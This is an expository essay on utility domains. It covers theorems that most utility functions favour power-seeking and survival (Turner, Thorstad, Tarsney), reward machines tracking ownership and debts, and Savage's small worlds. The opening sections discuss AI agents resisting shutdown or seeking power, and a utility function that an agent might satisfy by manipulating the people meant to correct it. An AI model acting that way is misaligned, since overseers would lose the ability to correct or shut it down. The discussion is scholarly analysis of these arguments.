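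In Turner's gridworld, an agent starts in the middle and can go left, where it can settle in either of two states, or right, where it can settle in any of three. If each state has its own utility, the rule guarantees only that at least 1/2 of the versions favour going right, because just one copy of the two states on the left fits into the three on the right without overlap. Turner conjectured that a sharper rule would give 3/5. If all five utilities differ, the best state is on the right in 3/5 of the arrangements, which confirms that figure for this gridworld.

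Now suppose the agent cares only about the shape it is standing on. The left offers a triangle, and the right offers a circle and a star. A utility function consists of three numbers, one for each shape. The triangle gets the highest number in only a third of the arrangements, so the guaranteed share of arrangements that favour going right rises to 2/3.

This calculation is valid because the features respect the symmetry of the environment. Starting from the triangle state, we can swap it with the star state and then read off the shape, or read off the shape and then swap the labels "triangle" and "star". Both orders give a star. Whenever the two orders give the same result, a symmetry among states carries over to the features.

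Results on power-seeking can change when utility depends on a state's coordinates instead of being assigned to each state separately. Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0). If it goes left, it can settle at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and if it goes right, at (1, 0) or (1, 1). As raw states, the two sides are symmetric, since each offers two places to settle. But if utility is ax + by, we can permute only the weights a and b. With a = −1 and b = −2, the best state on the left is worth 3 and the best on the right is worth −1. Swapping the weights leaves the best on the left at 3 and lowers the best on the right to −2. Both orderings of the weights therefore favour going left, whereas both would favour going right if the weights were positive.

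The result therefore depends on both the choice of features and the weights someone might plausibly give them. Turner imagines an agent in the strategy game *StarCraft* whose score is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent should gather that resource and try to survive. If all the weights are negative, it should throw its resources away, after which it has no reason to avoid losing. Rearranging negative weights never produces a positive one, so we can't determine which kind of agent to expect by counting permutations.

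### Utility over policies

A policy also covers what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Another commenter argued to Turner that this matters for some things we might want an agent to care about, such as human control over an AI system. The same point applies to someone who wants their sister to be able to overrule them. Her ability to do so depends on what would happen if she objected, and a history in which she never objects may contain no information about that.

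The commenter therefore considered histories of actions and observations both too broad and too narrow a domain. A utility function over them can assign different values to two sequences of actions with identical effects, but it can't depend on what would have happened if events had gone differently.

Turner's answer was a utility function over ordinary histories that partly solves the problem. It assigns 0 to any history in which the agent disables the means of correcting it, and a positive value that depends on the final state to every other history. He admitted that this was a hack. The function forbids particular actions without representing anybody's control, and an agent might maximise it by manipulating the people who are supposed to correct the agent.

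Utility over policies can represent the sister's veto, but the commenter thought it far too general, since it can reward any pattern of behaviour for its own sake. The commenter suggested restricting it to functions of the form

U(π) = r(f(π)),

where f extracts the features of a policy's behaviour that matter and r assigns values to them. Perhaps the vast majority of policies lead to nearly the same features, as random twitching does, while a few can bring about a wide range of them. Most choices of r would then favour one of these few. The commenter did not know how to make this precise, and the suggestion depends heavily on f, which is again an abstraction that somebody has to choose.

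### What a majority of permutations can predict

A share of 8/9 does not mean that an actual agent has an 8/9 probability of trying to stay alive. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes two readings of the claim that most permutations favour an option. If the claim is about how a particular agent deliberates, it is irrelevant, because the agent maximises its own expected utility, which already accounts for any uncertainty about its values. If the claim is about how agents acquire their values, it assumes that designers or circumstances could easily have produced the permuted values instead, which needs a separate argument.

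Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we permute the true moral values of these four acts, helping her is best in only a quarter of the permutations, but nobody would infer from this that a person of even moderate decency is likely to harm her.

He also uses the same counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and most permutations favour entering it.

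This happens easily, as the pixel example shows. Suppose a dead agent can still flip the pixels of a private five-pixel image that has no effect on anything else. Death now leads to 5⁹ = 1,953,125 observation histories. That is enough for seven separate copies of the histories in which the agent survives, so at least 7/8 of the versions favour death.

Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If a sophisticated agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same as being shut down, then the prediction rests on assumptions about what agents value and no longer on counting. If agents would go to Dreamland, then there is an easy remedy for agents that resist being shut down. The first option seems more plausible to me, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy for it too. It implies that the outcome domain should merge states that the agent has no reason to distinguish.

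Weighting utility functions by simplicity doesn't justify the prediction either. One participant in the discussion of Turner's results suggested that simple functions are more likely, and that a permuted function is only slightly more complex than the original. But specifying one of 262,144 (2¹⁸) permutations takes about 18 bits. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, each permuted function is at most about 1/262,144 as likely as the original, so together they are no more likely than the original alone. The participant withdrew the claim. Simple goals may still favour survival, but the permutation argument doesn't show that they do.

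Turner also has reservations about applying the theorems to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards its behaviour receives. In 2023 he wrote that his result on observation histories was correct in its narrow claims but irrelevant in practice to making AI systems safe, because it treated the reward function as the trained system's goal. Rewards change the program during training, but the trained program may pursue something else. Turner and Tadepalli had already made this point in a footnote. They speculated that different rewards would still lead to different goals, so most settings would still produce power-seeking, but Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved.

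### Random utilities and ignorance

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses explicit probabilities instead of counting permutations. He imagines an agent whose utility function is drawn at random, under three conditions meant to represent ignorance about what the agent wants. Every assignment of utilities is as likely as any permutation of it, no region of possible assignments has zero probability, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes.

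Tarsney then compares positions by the lotteries over final outcomes that each makes available. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose it. If a position extends the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even run a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

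The result is weaker if the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Suppose that going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping X and Y turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers a copy of it and a second lottery. But Z is equally likely in all three lotteries, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers X or Y. It goes up if it prefers X and down if it prefers Y, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to do either.

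The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objected that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. Tarsney replies that even his own simple results show that agents may make sacrifices to gain power, and that the results also cover more specific aims such as survival and free information. According to Thorstad, Gallow's own results support only a few general tendencies: agents keep their options open, preserve their current goals and leave less to chance. Gallow also argues that taking power from humans might close off options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

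Tarsney accepts that his results may predict little. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that no general ranking by power can order every pair of options. The exception is an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since a position from which it could bring about any lottery offers everything that any other position does.

His argument about survival also depends on the outcome domain. He reasons that a living agent has at least the options of a dead one, because it could get the same results by doing nothing. This is true if outcomes describe only what happens to the rest of the world. If outcomes are complete histories, an agent that sits still and an agent that has died produce different outcomes, and neither agent's set of lotteries contains the other's.

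The assumption of ignorance also depends on the domain of the utility function. A utility function drawn at random over final images gives equal value to all histories that end in the same image, whereas one drawn at random over histories almost never does. Someone who knows nothing about the pixel agent's goals could therefore put the chance that it prefers survival at 1/2, 8/9 or nearly 1, depending on which outcomes they treat symmetrically.

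## Preferences about ownership, debts and other rule-governed facts

Someone who cares about who rightfully owns a house needs a utility function that depends on more than the final state but less than the complete history. They care about a few past events, such as sales and gifts, but about almost nothing else that has happened to the house. Ownership is a protocol abstraction, so agreed rules determine which events count.

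### The title and the deed

Suppose Ann owned a house in 1990. Ben lives in it today, and a deed in the local archive names him as the owner. In one possible past, Ann sold him the house. In another, Ben forged her signature, and everyone who knew, including Ben, has forgotten. Both pasts could have led to the same building, the same paper in the archive and the same beliefs, in which case nothing anyone could inspect today would settle whether Ben is the rightful owner.

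The deed is only evidence of who owns the house. Buyers and courts rely on it because it is usually right and because nobody can trace the whole history of every house. But burning the deed or forging a new one doesn't change who the owner is.

An agent who only wants Ben's name on the property record will forge a deed if that is cheaper than buying the house, but an agent who wants Ben to have the title gains nothing from the forgery. If a fire destroys the archive, an agent who cares about titles will try to reconstruct the entries from copies and witnesses, while one who cares only about the record can write in whichever name they like. The record and the title usually agree, so an observer may see no difference between these agents until one has an opportunity to cheat.

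Some legal systems tie ownership more closely to the land register. Under the Torrens system, which South Australia introduced in 1858, entry in the register itself confers title. But an owner who registered through their own fraud can lose the house, so title still depends partly on past events.

### Institutional facts

The philosopher John Searle distinguished brute facts, such as the height of a mountain, from institutional facts, such as the fact that a piece of paper is a banknote. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argued that institutional facts exist because people collectively accept rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, Ann's signature on a contract (X) counts as the transfer of a house to Ben (Y) in a country that recognises such contracts (C).

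The context has to include other institutional facts. Ann's signature transfers the house only if she owns it when she signs. Whether she owns it depends on how the rule applied to earlier transfers, so title to the house depends on its history back to some first owner.

Debts fit the same pattern, but with events in place of physical objects. When Ben borrows ten pounds from Ann, his taking the money counts as incurring a debt, and his paying ten pounds back counts as cancelling it.

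Searle's account is about what makes institutional facts exist, not how an agent should weigh them against other things. Weighing them requires the rules in a form that can be used in a utility function.

### An ownership automaton

A finite automaton has a finite number of internal states. It reads one symbol at a time and moves to its next state according to a fixed table. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, used automata of this kind to define rewards for reinforcement learning. Their reward machine reads events and has five parts, ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

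- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of final states, which may be empty.
- δᵤ gives the next state, given the present one and the events that have just happened.
- δᵣ gives the reward function that applies in each state.

A separate labelling function looks at each step in the environment and lists the events that occurred.

In their example, an agent moves around an office and earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent picks up the coffee. Reaching the office earns the reward in u₁ but not in u₀, even though the agent is standing in the same place.

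The house needs only two machine states, "Ann owns it" (the starting state) and "Ben owns it". Suppose one of four types of event happens at each step. The table gives the owner and the name in the archive afterwards.

| Event | If Ann owned the house | If Ben owned the house | Name in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann signs it over to Ben | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Ben signs it over to Ann | Ann | Ann | Ann |
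| Somebody forges a deed in Ben's favour | Ann | Ben | Ben |
| Nothing relevant | Ann | Ben | Unchanged |

Over ten steps there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories. An arbitrary utility function must specify a number for each, while one that depends only on the final owner must specify just two. Since the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, an agent with the second kind of function can only favour Ann, favour Ben or be indifferent.

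Ann is the final owner in 524,800 histories and Ben in 523,776. The difference of 1,024 comes from the histories in which neither signs anything. An agent who cares about the record divides the same histories differently, because the final archive has Ann's name in only 349,526 of them. In the other 175,274 histories in which she owns the house, about a sixth of the total, the archive has Ben's name. Someone who considered all the histories equally likely and then found Ben's name in the archive should be about 75 per cent confident that Ben owns the house. This uncertainty matters to an agent who cares about the title, but not to one who cares about the record.

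A utility function over the final owner and the agent's money also rules out some behaviour. Suppose Ben pays a lawyer to transfer his house to Ann and then pays again to get it back. He still owns the house but has less money, so this cannot be his best plan if he could have done nothing. A utility function over complete histories could make it his best plan, as it did for the circular traveller, by valuing the round trip for its own sake.

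We can also assign the utility step by step. If v(Ann) and v(Ben) are the two numbers, the agent gains v(Ben) − v(Ann) whenever the title passes to Ben and loses the same amount whenever it passes back. The intermediate gains and losses cancel, so the total is v(final owner) − v(Ann).

These rewards depend on the past if the state describes only the physical world, but only on the latest step if the state is a pair (s, u), where s is the physical state and u is the state of the machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues observed that such pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which every policy earns the same expected return as in the original problem. The idea is older than reward machines. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) includes a reward that the agent receives only the first time a condition holds, so the added memory needs only two values.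 Forming the pairs is useful because all the usual methods for solving MDPs then apply, as *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) points out.

Much depends on the labelling function, which has to distinguish a genuine signature from a forged one, even when that is the point in dispute. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the agent can detect the relevant events. An agent that can't detect them has to act on probabilities about who owns the house.

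### When utility over histories reduces to rewards

In a trivial sense, any utility function over histories is a sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the reward for a step t after a history h as the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by t. When we add up these rewards, everything cancels except the utility of the whole history, less that of the empty one. But to calculate them, the agent may have to remember everything that has ever happened. The interesting theorems concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

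Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start with the four VNM axioms for lotteries over histories and add a fifth, memorylessness:

h·L ≽ h·M if and only if L ≽ M.

Here L and M are lotteries over ways of continuing from the present state, h is any past that leads to that state, and ≽ means "is at least as good as". The past may be good or bad, but it never reverses a preference between L and M.

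An agent satisfies these five axioms exactly when its preferences have a utility function of the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ),

where t is a single step, τ is whatever follows it, m(t) is a positive number, and the empty history has utility 0. To see why, fix a step t. By memorylessness, the agent ranks lotteries over what follows in the same way whether or not t comes first. Two VNM utility functions for the same preferences can differ only in their zero and their unit. The number r(t) shifts the zero, and m(t) changes the unit.

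Memorylessness therefore doesn't guarantee a plain sum of rewards, because a step can also change how much later steps matter. Suppose Ann signs a contract that halves everything she later earns from the house. Her ranking of later plans stays the same, but the differences in utility between them are halved, so m(t) is 1/2.

To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. For any two pasts h₁ and h₂ that lead to the same state, any lotteries N and K, and any probability p,

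p(h₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(h₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if

p(h₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(h₂·M) + (1 − p)K.

Choices between the mixtures measure how strong a preference is, because they compare the gain from having L instead of M with a separate gain from having K instead of N. Suppose after h₁, L is better than M by 2 units, and K is better than N by 3. With p = 1/2, the agent chooses the mixture that contains K. If h₂ doubled all later stakes, L would be better than M by 4 and the agent would choose the mixture that contains L. Additivity rules out this reversal by making every multiplier equal to 1, so that u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ).

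A still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, covers agents who care only about where they end up. It requires

pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)K if and only if pL′ + (1 − p)N ≽ pM′ + (1 − p)K

whenever L′ and M′ lead to the same final states as L and M with the same probabilities, even if they start elsewhere and take other routes. The utility of a history is then φ(last state) − φ(first state) for some function φ. Chess fits this description and gymnastics does not, since gymnasts are trying to perform the whole routine well. The payments for changes of title fit it too, once the state includes the owner.

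Bowling and colleagues cover plain sums and discounted ones with a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Each step t has a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and for any two lotteries A and B over what follows,

[1/(1 + γ)] (t·A) + [γ/(1 + γ)] B ~ [1/(1 + γ)] (t·B) + [γ/(1 + γ)] A,

where γ is short for γ(t) and ~ means "is exactly as good as". In terms of utilities, this is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

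Putting step t first shrinks the difference in value between any two futures by the same factor, γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, the agent doesn't mind which of two equally likely futures the step delays, even if one is much better than the other.

The VNM axioms and this one hold exactly when u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h), where h is now what follows t. Setting every γ(t) to 1 gives additivity, and allowing any positive number gives memorylessness. (Bowling and colleagues also allow zero in the second case, but a step with γ(t) = 0 would make the agent indifferent between all later events, which breaks memorylessness if it had any preference between them before.)

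The theorem gives conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. This hypothesis, from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, claims that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. A reasonable concern for rightful ownership can fail these conditions. Suppose Ben lives in the house and the archive names him as its owner. He could stay, or the house could go back to Ann. Somebody who cares about the rightful owner prefers that Ben stay if Ann sold him the house, and that it go back to Ann if he forged the deed. This violates memorylessness when both pasts lead to the same state. If the state includes who rightfully owns the house, the two pasts lead to different states, and the axiom no longer requires the same preference after both.

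### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the limits of rewards in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They started from a task, specified for example as a set of acceptable policies, and asked whether some Markov reward makes all of these policies optimal and every other policy worse.

One task that fails is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no reward function picks out exactly those four. Another has two states with two possible actions in each, and the agent must choose different actions in the two states. A parent who wants to give two houses to two children, Cara and Dan, one each, faces the same difficulty. Let a_C and a_D be the rewards for giving the first house to Cara or to Dan, and b_C and b_D the rewards for the second.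 If both fair plans achieve the highest possible total V,

a_C + b_D = V and a_D + b_C = V.

Adding these and rearranging gives

(a_C + b_C) + (a_D + b_D) = 2V.

Each bracket contains the total for giving both houses to the same child. Neither total can exceed V, so both must equal V, and the unfair plans are also optimal.

Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state failure to their new axiom, because the better second action depends on the first. A larger state again fixes the problem. If the state includes the owner of the first house, the parent can receive a reward for giving the second house to the other child. On the grid, adding the agent's previous move to the state is enough.

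In a third example from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can make one better than the other, even with a record of the past, because both policies produce the same histories. The sister's veto in the previous section raised this problem, and preferences about property can too. An owner who lends out a house may want the tenant to be willing to leave if asked, even if nobody ever asks. The automaton records who has the title, but not whether anyone would respect it.

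Inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

### Debts and longer memories

A machine with finitely many states can't count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state. A debt can raise this problem, because what Ben owes depends on how often he has borrowed and repaid. If the bank limits him to £100 and he borrows in whole pounds, 101 machine states are enough to track his debt, but no finite number is enough if the bank sets no limit.

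*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters that the machine can raise or lower but not take below zero. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent sees the letter A some number of times, then B, and must then see C exactly as many times as it saw A. If each A is a pound borrowed and each C a pound repaid, the agent earns its reward by clearing the debt. The machine needs only two working states and one counter. Over ten steps, with at most £1 borrowed at each, the counter can take eleven values.

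Some obligations also depend on order. If Ann lends a book to Ben and Ben lends it to Cara, Cara should return it to Ben, who should then return it to Ann. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) handle such cases with a stack, a list in which the machine can read and remove only the latest entry. In their example, an agent finds treasure in a maze and must leave by retracing its route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes it when the agent reverses that move on the way out.

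With four directions and up to ten moves, the number of possible stacks is

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,101.

This is more than the number of ten-step histories of the house, so the stack has become an almost complete record of the past. But the agent in the maze needs to see only the top entry, which leaves five cases (four directions or an empty stack). Similarly, Cara has to remember only that she got the book from Ben. According to Varricchione and colleagues, such a limited view is enough when all situations that look alike to the agent have the same value and the same best actions.

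More memory doesn't remove every limit. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares seventeen ways of stating an objective. It proves that reward machines and linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "eventually" and "always", can each express tasks that the other cannot. Suppose Ann's family wants the house back eventually and doesn't care when. A return next year and a return in a thousand years satisfy a temporal formula equally, whereas a discounted reward for the return is higher if it happens sooner. Arbitrary functions of histories can express either attitude, but the paper describes them as generally intractable to optimise.

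### Disputed and revised rules

People who agree on every event may still disagree about who owns something. Under Italian law, someone who buys a stolen painting in good faith can become its owner at once, while English law usually leaves the title with the victim for at least some years. The painting can therefore have different owners under the two sets of rules, even though the history is the same. An agent that cares about ownership has to decide whose rules it cares about.

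They may also disagree about the starting state. If Ann and Ben both claim to have been the first owner, the dispute ends as soon as either signs the house over to the other. But if Ann's grandfather took the land from someone by force, the later signatures between Ann and Ben may not have transferred a good title.

If the rules can change, we can include the rule book in the machine's state and treat new laws as events. Two owners and two rule books then give four states. This works only for changes that somebody has anticipated, and retroactive changes are harder to handle. In the 1990s, several countries in central and eastern Europe gave former owners or their heirs back the houses that communist governments had confiscated decades earlier. A machine that stored only the current owner would have discarded the names needed to apply the new rules. Reducing a million histories to two numbers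 was safe only under the old rules, so an agent that expects the rules to change has a reason to keep more information about the past than it needs for its present preferences.

Refining a description causes trouble only when it changes how events are classified. Adding whether there is a rug in the hall changes nothing, because the machine doesn't use that fact. But a finer description might reveal that Ann signed at gunpoint. Signatures would then split into two types of event, only one of which transfers the house.

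### Whether a larger state removes the contrast

Once the state includes the title, utility depends only on the state, as it did when the state was a complete diary. The contrast between states and histories might therefore seem to be only a matter of notation.

A preference about the title to Ann's house is formally a utility function over histories, but such functions differ in how much memory they require, whatever notation is used. Two pasts that lead to the same physical state can share a machine state if every possible continuation would earn the same rewards after either of them. The smallest adequate machine has one state for a Markov reward and two for the title to Ann's house. An agent can therefore keep track of the title, whereas an arbitrary function of histories may need a separate state for every past.

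The title also differs from ordinary parts of the state. In the pairs (s, u), the probabilities of the next physical state depend on s and the agent's action, but not on u. A house that Ben bought will decay at the same rate as an identical one that he stole, and if all the evidence is the same, the neighbours will treat him the same. No one could determine the owner by experimenting on the house, and merging states solely because they behave alike (discussed in a later section) would discard the title.

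A small memory does not by itself exclude strange behaviour either. A reward machine with a single state is enough for Shah's construction if the policy depends only on the present state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give such a reward, +1 for an action that matches the policy and −1 for any other. Ben's pointless sale and repurchase was irrational because his utility depended only on who the owner was and how much money he had, which was an assumption about what he cares about.

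## Savage's small worlds

Someone who keeps track of who owns a house but ignores the rest of its past has simplified the world in order to choose. The statistician Leonard Savage thought every real decision rests on this kind of simplification. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he worked out how a simplified world relates to the full one and found a way the simplification can mislead a person whose preferences are perfectly consistent.

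### Acts, bets and probabilities

In Savage's theory, a state describes everything relevant that the person is uncertain about, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. *On rereading Savage* (2021) compares an act to a bet on a horse race, in which the states are the possible winners and the consequences are the payoffs. Unlike VNM lotteries, these bets have no given probabilities.

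In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must either use a sixth, which may be rotten, or waste it.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

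Preferences between bets reveal probabilities. If the cook would rather win a prize when the egg is good than win the same prize when it is rotten, Savage infers that the cook considers a good egg more probable. His postulates ensure that such comparisons fit together:

- P1: The person ranks all acts, without cycles.
- P2: States in which two acts have the same consequence make no difference to which act is better. This is the counterpart of Independence.
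- P3: If one consequence is better than another, it is still better given any event that the person considers possible.
- P4: Which of two events the person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- P5: The person prefers some act to some other.
- P6: The person can divide the world into events so improbable that changing the consequence in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference.

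A seventh postulate matters only for acts with infinitely many consequences.

P6 turns comparisons into numbers. Suppose the cook has a spinner that is equally likely to stop anywhere on its dial. We can enlarge a sector of the dial until the cook is indifferent between betting on the sector and betting that the egg is good. If the sector then covers nine tenths of the dial, the cook's probability for a good egg is 0.9. Once the states have probabilities, every act amounts to a lottery over consequences, and utilities follow much as they do in the VNM theorem. The person prefers act f to act g exactly when

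Σ P(s) · u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) · u(g(s)).

Savage's theory requires a person to have preferences over far more acts than they can perform. The omelet problem has two states and six consequences, so there are 6² = 36 possible acts, or functions from states to consequences. The cook must rank all 36, though only three are available.

### The grand world

The omelet problem leaves out some uncertainties and later choices, and Savage's remedy is always to enlarge it. If the cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg ruins an omelet, there are four states, one for each pairing of an answer with a condition of the egg. If the cook would have to choose between toast and a restaurant after ruining the omelet, "break it into the bowl" becomes several acts, each with a different plan for that choice.

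Taken to its limit, this procedure would have the cook choose, once and for all, a policy for the rest of their life. Savage linked this to the proverb "Look before you leap". He called the extreme version "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could carry out anything like it, even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess. He also doubted whether anyone could define "the entire history of the universe" precisely enough to use it as a state.

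So people also cross bridges when they come to them, as the opposite proverb advises. Savage understood this as confining attention to a small world, where it is feasible to look before leaping. He could give no general rule for selecting a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. *Making decisions in large worlds* accepts this restriction and argues that rational choice outside small worlds requires something other than Savage's theory.

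A small world is a partition of the grand world's states. If the grand world concerns which of a dozen eggs are rotten, it has 2¹² = 4,096 states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg can use a small world with two states, each of which groups 2,048 grand-world states. Savage insisted that the small world neglects distinctions between states but doesn't leave any states out.

The consequences are coarse as well. The results of winning a car depend on the price of petrol, the winner's eyesight and much else. Savage therefore treated each small-world consequence as a grand-world act, a function from complete states to what finally happens. To find what a lottery ticket yields in a complete state s, we look up the group that contains s, see which prize the ticket gives in that group, and then see what that prize brings in s. Every small-world act thus corresponds to one grand-world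 act and has that act's position in the person's ranking.

Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if these inherited preferences satisfy all his postulates. It is a microcosm if the probabilities and utilities that the postulates yield also agree with those of the grand world. He showed that the expected values of the prizes in the grand world always serve as utilities in a pseudo-microcosm, but the probabilities may differ from those of the grand world.

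### A coherent preference with the wrong probability

Let R be the event that the morning ferry arrives on time, with probability 0.5. The prize is an afternoon's boat hire, worth 1 in fair weather and 0 otherwise. Fair weather has probability 0.8 if the ferry is on time and 0.4 if it is late, because the same fog affects both. For this purpose, the grand world has four states.

| State | Probability | Boat hire if R | Boat hire if not R |
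|---|---|---|---|
| On time, fair | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| On time, foul | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Late, fair | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Late, foul | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Suppose a small world includes the ferry but not the weather, and its only consequences are "boat hire" and "nothing". The bet on R is worth twice as much as the bet against it, so the agent appears to think R twice as probable as not-R, which would give R a probability of 2/3.

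The spinner gives the same answer. Boat hire for certain is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so boat hire on a sector that covers two thirds of the dial is worth 0.4, the same as the bet on R. The agent breaks no postulate. Boat hire is better than nothing given any event the small world can describe, and P4 cannot fail with only two consequences. P6 fails with only two states, so the small world needs something like the spinner to satisfy it.

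Savage's general formula explains the figure. If h and g are two small-world consequences and h is the better one, the probability that bets reveal for an event B is

Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the true grand-world probability and E is the expected value. The formula weights each event by how much more h is worth than g when that event occurs. Here it gives 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 2/3. Q equals P for every event only if the average advantage of h over g is the same whichever small-world event occurs.

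The error does no harm within the small world. Multiplying 2/3 by the utility of boat hire, 0.6, gives 0.4, the correct value of the bet. But the agent can lose money by using that probability elsewhere. If the probability is taken to be 2/3, paying 60p for a bet that returns £1 if the ferry is on time seems worthwhile, but the agent loses 10p on average.

In practice, few people derive probabilities from a complete set of preferences. They are more likely to estimate probabilities and utilities separately and then multiply them. An agent who correctly judges that R has a probability of 0.5 and that boat hire is worth 0.6 will then value the bet at 0.3. If offered a sure alternative worth 0.35, the agent will take it and give up a bet that is actually worth 0.4. Both estimates are correct, but the small world has no way to show whether multiplying them gives the bet's true value.

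Adding a second kind of prize can expose the problem. Suppose the agent can bet either on the ferry or on a sector that covers 0.6 of the dial. If the prize is boat hire, the agent prefers to bet on the ferry, which is worth 0.4 against 0.36 for the sector. If the prize is cash, which is worth the same in any weather, the agent prefers the sector, because its chance is 0.6 and the ferry's is 0.5. A small world that contains both prizes therefore violates P4. But the violation appears only if somebody thinks to include a prize whose value varies with the weather differently from the others. If the prizes are one, two and three hours of boat hire, with values in fixed proportion, they all depend on the weather in the same way and no conflict arises. Savage used a mathematical example with this feature.

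Savage thought the risk of being fooled like this was remote, but he was uneasy that he couldn't find a usable test for it. Checking that h keeps its advantage over g seems to require knowledge of the grand world. He felt confident about a draw of numbered tickets from a drum, because the number drawn normally has no bearing on what a car or a thousand dollars is worth to the winner. In many decisions, though, the value of a prize depends on what happens. A ski pass is worth more if it snows, and a walking holiday is worth more to someone who stays healthy.

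Money can also fail the test. Suppose a harbour café takes £144 on days when the ferry is on time and £64 when it is late, and its owner's utility is the square root of the day's money. An extra £36 raises utility from 12 to about 13.4 if the ferry is on time and from 8 to 10 if it is late. Someone who inferred the owner's probability that the ferry is on time from bets for £36 would get about 0.41, when it is really 0.5.

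The owner's café and bet are in effect two gambles that depend on the same ferry, and a small world for the bet alone omits that connection. According to *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, Savage's axioms don't imply that maximising expected utility inside a small world is best unless gambles in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. Without independence, the best rule may be nonlinear, so someone who seems to violate expected utility theory in a small world may be following it in a larger one. *Small worlds*, a later paper, models a person whose probabilities are coherent within each small world but not necessarily across them.

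### Consequences that are the same in every state

Savage's derivation also assumes that, for every consequence, some act produces it in every state. These constant acts let him rank consequences apart from the circumstances in which they occur. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that some of these acts are strange. The cook would have to consider an act that produces a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten, and a traveller would have to consider arriving by plane even when the airline has cancelled the flight. An agent can easily imagine such acts, but must also rank them alongside the real options.

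Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough, provided that one is better than the other. Take "nothing" and "£10", with utilities 0 and 1, and suppose that £10 has the same value in every state. A six-egg omelet is possible only if the sixth egg is good, which has a probability of 0.9. Ask the cook to compare two acts:

- a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and nothing otherwise
- £10 if the egg is good and the spinner stops in a chosen sector, and nothing otherwise.

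Suppose the cook is indifferent when the sector covers half the dial. The second act then pays out with probability 0.45 and is worth 0.45. The first act yields the omelet with probability 0.9, so the omelet's utility is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. The cook can make this comparison without imagining an omelet made with a rotten egg.

The method covers every consequence that some act could produce with nonzero probability. It yields expected utilities only for acts with finitely many consequences, but Gaifman and Liu consider these sufficient for the decisions people actually face. They also show that the probabilities can be derived from a countable collection of events, whereas Savage's proof needed an uncountable one.

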